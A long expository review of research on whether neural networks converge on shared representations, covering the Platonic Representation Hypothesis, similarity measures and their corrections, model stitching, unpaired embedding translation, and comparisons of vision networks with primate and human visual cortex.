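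Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on small photographs in ten categories. Two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. This shows that networks can perform almost equally well and still represent the categories differently. It doesn't show that this can happen when their outputs are nearly equal, because the outputs of these two networks were not especially close (the KL divergence was about 1.1). The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten clusters.

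A stricter measure of the difference between outputs, which takes the unlikely labels into account, guarantees similar representations when it is smaller than 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. For 1,000 dimensions, that threshold is 0.0005. The outputs of Nielsen and colleagues' photograph classifiers were not close enough for the guarantee to apply, even with two dimensions. On a simple artificial task, however, wider networks tended to be more alike, both in their outputs by this measure and in their representations, which gives some support to convergence.

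These results concern only the last layer. They also leave a gap in the argument for inevitable convergence. Zippering starts from a close match at the last layer, and good performance on a hard task doesn't by itself produce that match.

### Three pressures towards one representation

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is bolder than contravariance because it also covers networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data. Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT, who proposed it in a paper of the same name, suggest three pressures that could make such networks converge.

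Their first argument for convergence is based on the number of tasks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the contravariance principle again, and predicting the next word in all kinds of text amounts to learning a great many tasks at once. Their second argument is based on capacity. If there is a best possible representation, a small network may be unable to produce it, and two small networks may learn different approximations of it. Larger networks are more likely to be able to produce the best one.

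Capacity could equally make networks less alike, since a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. Huh and colleagues ask what would stop a network with a billion parameters from recognising dogs in some needlessly complicated way. Their answer is the third pressure, a bias towards simple solutions. Developers add some of this bias deliberately, for instance by penalising large weights, and some seems to arise without any such penalty. Huh and colleagues also suppose that the bias gets stronger as networks grow.

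The two theories have different implications for large networks. Cao and Yamins suggest that training constrains a network most when it is just large enough for the task. In Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, adding unused units to a layer weakens the guarantee. Yamins and Nayebi reply that larger language models keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that training uses much of the extra capacity. That is plausible, but they have not measured m for any large model, and they say doing so would require experiments such as removing units or retraining with narrower layers.

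### Why pictures and words could give the same similarities

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data, such as pictures or words, records every event in its own way. A network learns from one kind of data by contrastive training, which uses some pairs of observations that occurred close together and others combined at random. The network scores each pair by multiplying the two representations unit by unit and adding up the products. Training raises the scores of pairs that occurred close together and lowers the scores of random pairs.

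Suppose that a share s of the pairs are real. The pair (x, y) then turns up as a real pair with probability s·P(x, y), and as a random one with probability (1 − s)·P(x)P(y). The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio between these, so

f(x)·f(y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] + log [s / (1 − s)].

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of x and y. It is positive if x and y occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair.

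For example, let a be a baseball glove, b a baseball bat and c a bat of the animal kind. Each makes up a quarter of all observations, so P(a) = P(b) = P(c) = 0.25. Gloves and baseball bats often appear together, with P(a, b) = 0.125, but gloves never appear with the animal, so P(a, c) = 0. If gloves and baseball bats appeared independently, they would occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Their PMI is therefore log₂(0.125/0.0625) = log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

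Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the observations are pictures or words. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word of its own, the probabilities are the same in both, and so is every PMI. A vision network and a language network would then have the same representations apart from a rotation and a shift, which would give them a CKA score of 1. (The full proof also assumes that the world is smooth enough, which rules out pairs that never occur, like a and c, since their PMI would be minus infinity.)

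Now suppose that the language has only one word, "bat", for both b and c. The word has probability 0.5, and it appears with "glove" with probability 0.125 + 0 = 0.125. If the two words were independent, they would also appear together with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the PMI falls to log₂ 1 = 0. The vision network represents gloves and baseball bats as related, while the language network represents "glove" and "bat" as unrelated. More data would not make the two networks agree, because each has learned the correct statistics for its own kind of data.

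A real language model can usually tell from context which kind of bat a sentence is about, so less information is often lost than in this example. But a caption always leaves out some of what is in a photograph, and text can express things that a photograph can't show, such as someone's belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof fails when observations lose information. They suggest a weaker version, in which the information that two kinds of data share limits how closely the representations can match.

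They also tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in photographs and calculated the PMI of each pair. They then took the representations of 20 colour words from language models. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as a standard map of human colour perception does. Colour is a favourable case, though, because it has only three dimensions and most languages have plenty of words for it.

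Later proofs have the same problem with lossy data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) considers networks that learn to give two related views similar representations. It assumes that any two states of the world look different in every kind of data, and that the best solutions to the training problem differ only by a rotation. Under these assumptions, pictures and words are two sets of labels for the same states, so networks trained on either solve the same problem and reach the same solution, up to a rotation.

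A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), objects that captions lose information, so the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments it is meant to explain. A second problem arises if the two views are observations of a single scene, as the original paper's introduction describes them. Under the theorem's assumptions, both views then correspond to exactly the same state. Any function of the state gives them the same representation, so training doesn't favor one function over another, and two perfectly trained networks could have nothing in common.

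*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies a simple kind of network in which every layer is linear. It proves that two such networks learn the same representations, up to rotation and scale, when training reaches a global minimum. This holds even if the networks receive differently transformed versions of the data. The result fails if the size or direction of the remaining errors depends on the input, which seems likely for most real tasks because some inputs are harder than others.

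### The case for many solutions

Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that quite different mechanisms can perform the same function, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. Cao and Yamins take this possibility seriously. If evolution found the only solution to a task, or if several lineages arrived at similar solutions independently, a trained network should resemble the brain. But evolution may instead have happened to find one of several good solutions, which descendants kept because it was too difficult to change. Biologists would then see the same structure in every living species and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the task requires it.

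Brains also work under limits that most networks don't. They have to grow from an embryo, run on little energy and use only the proteins and cell types that evolution has produced. By Cao and Yamins's definition, recognising objects within those limits is harder than doing so without them. An unconstrained network could therefore use any solution available to the brain, as well as many that no brain could grow or power. Researchers can narrow this gap by adding biological limits to a model, such as a penalty on wiring length.

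The tasks also differ. Primate vision evolved to help an animal get around, while most vision networks learn from photographs. Cao and Yamins expect different tasks and resources to produce different solutions, so they regard the remaining differences between networks and primates as what their principle predicts. This is fair, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a difference can always be taken as evidence that the tasks were not similar and hard, just as likeness is taken as evidence that they were. An independent measure of hardness, such as m, would make the principle easier to test.

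### From shared statistics to shared reality

Huh and colleagues named their hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners mistake shadows for the real world. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and larger networks supposedly recover more of the world that casts them. Several philosophical papers from 2026 accept that networks share some structure but reject this interpretation of it.

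Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that the word "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including the words for serpents and monsters, and that pictures of dragons have similar neighbours too. These representations can't be converging on real dragons, because there are none. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe our reactions more than the world. The same bowl of water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. Ramidi and Scharp propose that representations match because people's experience has certain patterns, which people reproduce in everything they write, draw and photograph.

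Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a system is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or anything that looks like a dog. Researchers can't tell which by comparing the pattern with another network's, because the other network may respond to the horse in the same way. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the pattern for, so researchers would have to study the network's internal workings. They also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the measured convergence disappears after correcting for network size, although agreement about nearest neighbours remains.

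*Reality and Practice* points out that the contrastive derivation ends in a statistic of how often observations occur together, and does not require a deeper reality behind them. The paper prefers an interpretation based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which networks converge on people's current use of words and images, which changes over time.

Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this by allowing that an "event" may be only an index for observations, with no further physical meaning. That reading weakens most of the criticisms, but also the claim that networks are discovering a reality behind their data. It may still be enough for comparisons with human brains. If networks learn the patterns of human experience, they could well come to resemble the brains that have those experiences. A network trained on data from a very different source might not.

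### Likeness from human data and human choices

If hard tasks force systems towards one solution, the source of the data should matter little as long as the task stays the same. But almost all training data come from people. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from about eye level, and that image compression discards details people rarely notice. Engineers chose standard audio formats to suit human hearing. A vision network and a language network therefore both learn from data shaped by human perception, and some of their similarity may come from that.

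This problem affects language models most, because they learn from text produced by the same kind of brain that researchers compare them with. A model could predict activity in the brain's language network partly because it learned regularities that human brains put into the text. Comparisons with monkeys are somewhat safer because monkeys don't produce the captions or category labels used in training, although they see much as we do.

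Researchers' choices can also make networks resemble brains. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many developers set out to imitate human reasoning and performance, so the field may keep human-like designs and abandon others that would have worked. Cao and Yamins partly answer this by saying that the networks that best predicted neural responses came from engineers who wanted to win image classification contests and knew almost nothing about neuroscience. But they concede that those engineers may have used designs distantly inspired by the brain, and winning the contests required matching labels that people had chosen.

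Ramidi and Scharp suggest testing these explanations in simulated worlds, where researchers control the underlying causes and can generate pictures, sounds and text from them. Researchers could then add noise to one kind of data, or remove part of it, and see whether separately trained networks still recover the same structure. Ramidi and Scharp also propose comparing networks trained on human data with recordings from other species, whose bodies and surroundings differ from ours.

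## Comparing trained networks with one another

Trained networks are much easier to compare with one another than with a brain. Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, and a network usually responds the same way each time it receives the same input. If hard tasks have few good solutions, separately trained networks should learn similar ones.

Most of the recent work starts from two experiments in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In the first, Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and data, and measured how well each transferred to a range of visual tasks. They then took a set of photographs of places and compared which ones each model represented as most similar (their nearest neighbours). Models that did well on most of the tasks tended to represent the photographs in similar ways, while weaker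 models varied more.

This result may only mean that stronger models trained on similar photographs are better at picking up the quirks of those photographs, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out. Agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data would be more convincing, so the second experiment compared vision models with language models. Each vision model processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each language model processed the captions, and the researchers calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score for each pair of models with k = 10.

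Better language models scored higher, up to 0.16, against a chance level of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. So a model of pictures and a model of text had one or two neighbours in ten in common, which is well above chance but far from a single shared representation.

### Scores that rise without any likeness

Large networks tend to have more layers than small ones, and more units in each layer. Gröger and colleagues showed that having more layers or more units per layer can raise a similarity score even when two networks have nothing in common.

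Width matters most for measures such as CKA. Two tables of independent random numbers, with n rows for the items and d columns for the units, have an expected CKA score of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 units and 0.89 for 8,192. The score rises with width because random points in a space with many dimensions are almost all perpendicular to each other. Each item is then similar only to itself in both tables, so the tables match. The units of a real network are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the problem because their chance level with k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width.

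Depth affects the reported similarity because nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had a random one, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance. They took the level τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed and rescaled each real score s:

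corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If a raw score were 0.8 and τ were 0.7, the corrected score would be 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close they were. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić, one of the researchers, says that what matters is "who is near whom". Her group calls the narrower claim that models agree on which items are neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

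The correction may be too strong for large models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that searching for the best layers first and correcting afterwards can remove a real trend, because the chance level grows with the number of dimensions a layer uses. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. It seems unlikely that larger LLaMA models become steadily less like vision models overall while sharing more neighbours with them. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

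### Neighbours, distances and attributes

Gröger and colleagues' comparison also changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two changes in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, using a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items with 1,023 links, chosen to make their total length as small as possible. The score is the proportion of links that two models share, and it rose with model size even after the shuffling correction.

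You and colleagues then reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two models. At the mildest setting, they put both models on the same scale and set the credit to the shorter length divided by the longer. The local score kept 86% of its value and the global score 83%, which suggests that the lengths typically differed by a fifth or less. Under a penalty a hundred times stricter, both kept about 6%. The scores were bound to fall somewhat, but the tendency of larger models to be more alike also faded as the penalty grew. Distances therefore seem to converge less than neighbours do, although they don't differ wildly between models.

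The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that the shortest set of links connecting all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that models shared, so the global score mostly repeated a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but showed no clear trend with model size.

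In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why neighbours might match better than distances. They propose that each object has a small number of attributes, and that a network represents the object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. A dog and a wolf both have fur, teeth and four legs, so they will be close together in any network that has learned these attributes. How close depends on the weights, which vary with the network's design and training. Bangachev and colleagues prove that, if a network's errors are small enough, the number of attributes two objects share largely determines whether they are neighbours.

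They tested this by using sparse autoencoders to break each network's activity into attributes. The lists of attributes often matched better between vision and language models than the original activity did. But Dhimoila and colleagues found that the parts such autoencoders produce do not reliably match across systems, so the explanation is still tentative.

Language models and text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers, agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested that the error for a word is inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often would have half the error. Some of the disagreement between networks may therefore come from too little training data rather than from different solutions.

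### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that 1,024 items are enough to test for a shared representation. In such a small set, there may be only one other car to match with a picture of a car, so a vision model and a language model will both match it with that one. In a set of millions, their matches may differ and still be sensible, because the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

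They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one neighbour. These scores are still thousands of times the chance level, but identical representations would have the same neighbours however many items there were. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same test.

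The score between vision and language hardly changed when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection to stay at 1% of the items. The original experiment used about the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that Huh and colleagues had measured agreement about broad categories. The link between agreement and ability fits this reading. Among a million items, better language models still agreed more with vision models about the nearest 1%, but no longer about the ten nearest neighbours.

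Poor captions could also explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Their agreement then reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad directions. It reached only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which uses the full ordering of distances.

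Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language models share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. They borrow the biologist von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, for the world as a particular animal perceives it. One of their results fits this inference less well. Within single categories, where only details are left to compare, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models, a higher percentage than for the whole set. The boundary between what the models share and what they don't may therefore not fall exactly between coarse and fine structure.

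They also tested pictures and captions that are not matched one to one. In one dataset, each caption had 12 computer-generated pictures. A picture's nearest neighbours were often other pictures of the same caption, while the nearest caption belonged to a different picture. Scores fell as the researchers added more pictures, even when they counted any picture with the right caption as a match. They attribute the drop to a flaw in the measure and do not take it as evidence against convergence, which seems right.

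Their last challenge concerns newer language models. Among 55 models, agreement with vision models levelled off for those stronger than any in the original study, when strength was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. The original trend line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average would. When strength was measured by tests of common sense or next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

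Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in larger collections is at least partly an effect of scale, because a query's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues also say that the test becomes finer, and base their argument on two vision models still passing it. The two groups disagree more about how much detail a shared representation has to include than about the numbers.

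The best reply on newer models comes from Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They suspected that Wikipedia captions were too short and noisy, and compared them with careful human-written descriptions of another set of pictures. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on the descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so the quality of the text seems to matter more than the quantity. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with this agreement, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with how things look.

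With the better descriptions, agreement between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3. That is higher than the agreement between the two halves of CLIP, which is trained to match pictures to their captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues found for two models of the same kind. These results again support the trend that agreement rises with model ability, but they do not show that the models agree in detail, because they too use ten neighbours and 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues had also rewritten the captions for their million pictures, which raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew.

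Factors other than model size also affect agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes a formula that predicts agreement from the amount of training and the share of training pairs that show the same state of the world. The formula predicted agreement in 85 new training runs about as well as repeating each run from a different random start would have.

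### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, which a similarity score does not measure. Researchers join the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another and train only a small adapter between them. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use what the early layers produce.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites several successful attempts to join different networks. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined an object-recognition network to a place-recognition network and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Other researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined model could describe pictures and answer questions about them.

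Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tried stitching on world models, which predict how an environment will change after a given action. Each model had a fixed vision network, which turned images into numbers, and a predictor that learned how those numbers change. The predictors all had the same design, but there were four kinds of vision network. Three (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) were transformers, and the fourth was a ResNet, an older design that slides small filters across the image.

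In most of the five simulated environments, the predictors attached to SigLIP and MAE became more like one attached to DINOv2 during training. This similarity does not come only from their vision networks, because it usually dropped in the first round of training and recovered later, often without the predictors becoming more like their own vision networks.

The predictor attached to the ResNet stayed different. In a maze task, it was the least similar even though it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the DINOv2 versions. Huh and colleagues might expect a weak model to differ, and the ResNet version did perform badly in several environments, but in the maze, comparable success was not enough to make the representations alike.

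Li and colleagues then stitched the transformer-based predictors together, using three layers from each, and had the stitched networks plan routes in two navigation tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Early layers | Later layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
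| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In the maze, every combination worked reasonably well. In the wall task, MAE's later layers could use the output of the other networks, but its early layers were almost useless to those networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker performance in the task, but that can't fully explain it, because MAE on its own still succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

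Successful stitching is also limited as evidence because the adapter is itself a small trained network, so it may help make two different representations compatible. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 stitching study by Damian Smith and colleagues, among other work, as showing that networks can work together even when their representations are misaligned.

### Translation without paired examples

An adapter learns from examples that show how one network's activity corresponds to the other's. The strongest constructive evidence for convergence comes from methods that don't use such examples. Someone with two maps of the same towns, one of them rotated and unlabeled, could match the towns by their layout alone if they form an irregular pattern. Similarly, if two networks arrange sentences in the same irregular pattern, a program should be able to translate between them by matching the patterns.

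In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent passages of text, from one network to another. Their program learns one map from network A's representations to network B's and another map back, without ever receiving both networks' representations of the same sentence. Training rewards the maps when a round trip ends close to where it started, a property called cycle consistency, and when the translated representations resemble B's. High width or a lucky choice of layers could not make such a translation land on the right sentence, so success requires the two networks to share some geometry.

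A good match in shape does not guarantee the right translation, however. In the toy example of two systems that each represent a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck, both sets of points form a rectangle with sides of 6 and 8. A program that matched them by shape would pair the wolf in one system with the car in the other, and every distance would agree. Real data are less symmetrical, but many similar items packed closely together could cause the same kind of mistake.

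In 2025, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures with words, also without paired examples, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two sets of photographs in 100 categories each. According to Koepke and colleagues, such results do not extend to real-world collections of pictures and text, which are much larger and messier. This fits their other evidence, since matching 100 categories needs only a shared coarse layout. Translation between text networks may succeed partly because the networks learn from much the same human writing.

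### From networks to brains

Agreement between networks limits how well they can all match a brain. If two networks share a fraction s of their nearest neighbours, the fraction a brain shares with each, averaged over the two networks, can be at most (1 + s)/2, because the brain can match both at once only where they match each other. This limit is 0.75 when s is 0.5, as for two models of the same kind, and 0.58 when s is 0.16. Where vision and language models arrange details differently, at most one of them can have the same arrangement as a given brain area.

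Two networks could agree on every neighbour and still both be quite unlike a brain. Most of the networks in these studies are transformers trained on overlapping internet data, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to the task. The ResNet in the world-model study is a small reason for caution, because a brain differs from a transformer far more than a ResNet does.

Huh and colleagues argue that brains and networks face the same basic problem of finding the structure in images, text and sounds, so brains should also use the solution that networks share. Researchers can test this with brain recordings by checking whether features common to many networks predict brain activity better than features found in only one.

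## Predicting visual cortex from vision networks

Interest in vision networks as models of the brain grew out of the finding that the networks that recognised objects best also best predicted the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' IT while the animals viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-generated object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared against randomly chosen natural scenes, so the background did not indicate the category.

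The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image. They left the filters' weights random and untrained, and varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers (one to three) and the size of the patch that each unit responds to. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the object's category from the outputs, and how well an encoding model could predict each IT site's responses from the same outputs.

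Among 2,016 networks with random settings, the correlation between recognition performance and IT prediction was 0.55. It rose to 0.78 among 2,043 networks from an automatic search for settings that improved recognition. The best of these networks predicted IT as well as networks from another search that optimized prediction of the IT recordings directly, although the recognition search never used those recordings.

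Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its parts for their accuracy on a separate set of objects and backgrounds. It recognised the test objects about as well as people and predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice that of the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted V4 well, so the order of its layers roughly matched that of the brain areas.

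The fact that both the network and IT separate the categories doesn't fully explain this, because a hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did. But all the candidates were convolutional networks, which already resemble the visual system in processing an image in stages and treating each part of it in the same way. The experiment therefore supports convergence among networks of roughly the right design. Yamins and colleagues concluded that neither the design nor good performance was enough on its own.

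### Brain-Score and the plateau

Brain-Score turned this kind of comparison into a public leaderboard. Anyone can submit a network, and the benchmark tests it on recordings and behavioural data, some of which are private. Its IT recordings include the dataset that Yamins and colleagues used, so much of the later evidence about progress depends on the same 168 sites. Malhotra and Bowers found that much of the networks' success in predicting these recordings came from the image backgrounds.

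Researchers at first expected scores to keep rising as networks improved. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training over 600 networks that varied in design, number of parameters and number of training images. They tested each network on Brain-Score recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and checked whether it tended to confuse the same objects as primates do.

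They then fitted a curve to each kind of score:

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the neural score approaches 0.48 and the behavioural score approaches 1. Increasing training from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45, but the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54.

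The curve for behaviour approaches its limit of 1 so slowly that a network would need roughly 10³² operations to score 0.9, about a hundred billion times as many as it needs to score 0.54. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold far beyond the networks they tested. It is safer to conclude only that, over the range they studied, the behavioural score kept improving after the neural score had nearly stopped.

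The limit of 0.48 is not directly comparable to the 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported. Their figure is a share of the explainable variance in IT, whereas 0.48 is a correlation, relative to the highest possible score and averaged over four areas. Squaring 0.48 gives about 23% of the explainable variance, so comparing the raw numbers would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed since 2014.

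Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use more computing power, C, is to increase data in proportion to C^0.7 and parameters in proportion to C^0.3. Ten times the computing power would then call for about five times as much data and twice as many parameters. The gains were largest in IT and smallest in V1 and V2, where convolutional networks already scored fairly well before any training. Training without labels led to a similar plateau, so labels alone probably don't cause it.

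### Do the most accurate networks match the brain less well?

Linsley and colleagues report that, on Brain-Score, networks became better at predicting IT as they classified more ImageNet photographs correctly, up to about 70%. (ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually in 1,000 categories.) Networks at that level explained about half of the variance in IT, and beyond that, more accurate networks tended to explain less.

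The trend line for this result needs careful interpretation because it follows the "Pareto frontier", which usually means the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and IT prediction. Past the network with the highest IT score, a line through these networks must slope down as accuracy rises, however well the other networks predict IT. Comparisons between individual networks are more convincing. EVA-02, released in 2023, was more accurate than people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, yet it predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

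Linsley and colleagues also found a reversal in a second set of IT recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy or more training data predicted IT better. Among the more accurate ones, neither design, size, nor training data explained the differences in score.

To test their idea that the most accurate networks rely on cues people don't use, they asked people in an online game to mark the parts of a photograph that mattered for recognising the object. They then compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, the match improved up to a point and then fell sharply. This fits their explanation, but the match and IT prediction peaked at different networks, so the result does not establish that the unfamiliar cues caused the lower IT scores.

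A different measure also shows a decline. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei take two categories, such as cars and planes, and find the direction in a system's activity that best separates them. Each image's position along that direction shows how car-like or plane-like the system's response is. The score is the correlation between two systems' positions for images of the same category, so it is high when the cars that produce more plane-like responses in one system also do so in the other.

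The two monkeys in Qian and colleagues' data scored 0.57 with each other, while 43 ImageNet networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and score. Networks trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24. The study used the last layer before the output for every network, whereas Brain-Score picks the layer that best fits each brain area. If the last layers of very accurate networks are closely adapted to the labels, an earlier layer might have matched the monkeys better.

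### Evidence that the match still improves

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI recordings from four people looking at photographs. The vision networks processed the photographs and the language models processed captions. More capable models were more similar to the brain, as measured by CKA. The correlation between capability and similarity was 0.53 for vision networks and 0.89 for language models.

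Shen and colleagues also tracked a few models during training. One family of vision networks reached about 85% of its final similarity to the brain after a fifth of its training, while accuracy rose more gradually. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance. The order alone doesn't show this, because a network could learn general features of images early and then spend the rest of training learning distinctions that barely affect CKA.

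*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) gives firmer evidence that scale can help, because it varies model size, amount of training and type of image within one family, DINOv3. All three affected how well the networks matched human brains. The largest networks, trained on the most images of the kind people see, matched best. Networks came to match early sensory areas first and needed much more training data to match prefrontal areas.

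These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A correlation of 0.53 across hundreds of networks, from weak to strong, could occur even if scores stopped rising or fell slightly among the strongest. Shen and colleagues do say that similarity keeps increasing as accuracy nears its limit, but they too describe diminishing returns.

The choice of networks probably explains little of the remaining disagreement, because Shen and colleagues took their vision networks from timm, the public library that Linsley and colleagues used for their second test. The recordings differ more. Electrodes in monkey IT sample one region closely, while Shen and colleagues averaged over much of the human cortex, including areas with little direct role in recognising objects.

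But the recordings can't be the whole explanation either. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) applied encoding models to eight datasets, including the fMRI dataset that Shen and colleagues used. Scores levelled off in every type of recording. More accurate networks still scored higher on average, but the gains were small among the most accurate networks.

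That leaves the measure as a likely cause. CKA gives most weight to a few broad directions of activity, and Gröger and colleagues showed that it can rise just because a network is wider, so some of the improvement may reflect size. The measure used by Qian and colleagues includes only the directions that separate categories, where networks trained on labels might differ most from monkeys. The plateau has the broadest support of the three patterns, since it appears across eight datasets and, according to Gokce and colleagues, with several measures. The decline and the continued rise depend more on how researchers compare networks with brains.

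### A common solution or a blunt test?

Networks with very different designs often predict visual cortex about equally well. An early workshop paper, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, compared 72 networks with fMRI recordings from 16 regions of the human visual system. Even large differences in design, such as having no convolution, made very little difference to how accurately the networks predicted the recordings. The training task had a clearer effect, and networks trained to categorise images or to learn without labels did relatively well.

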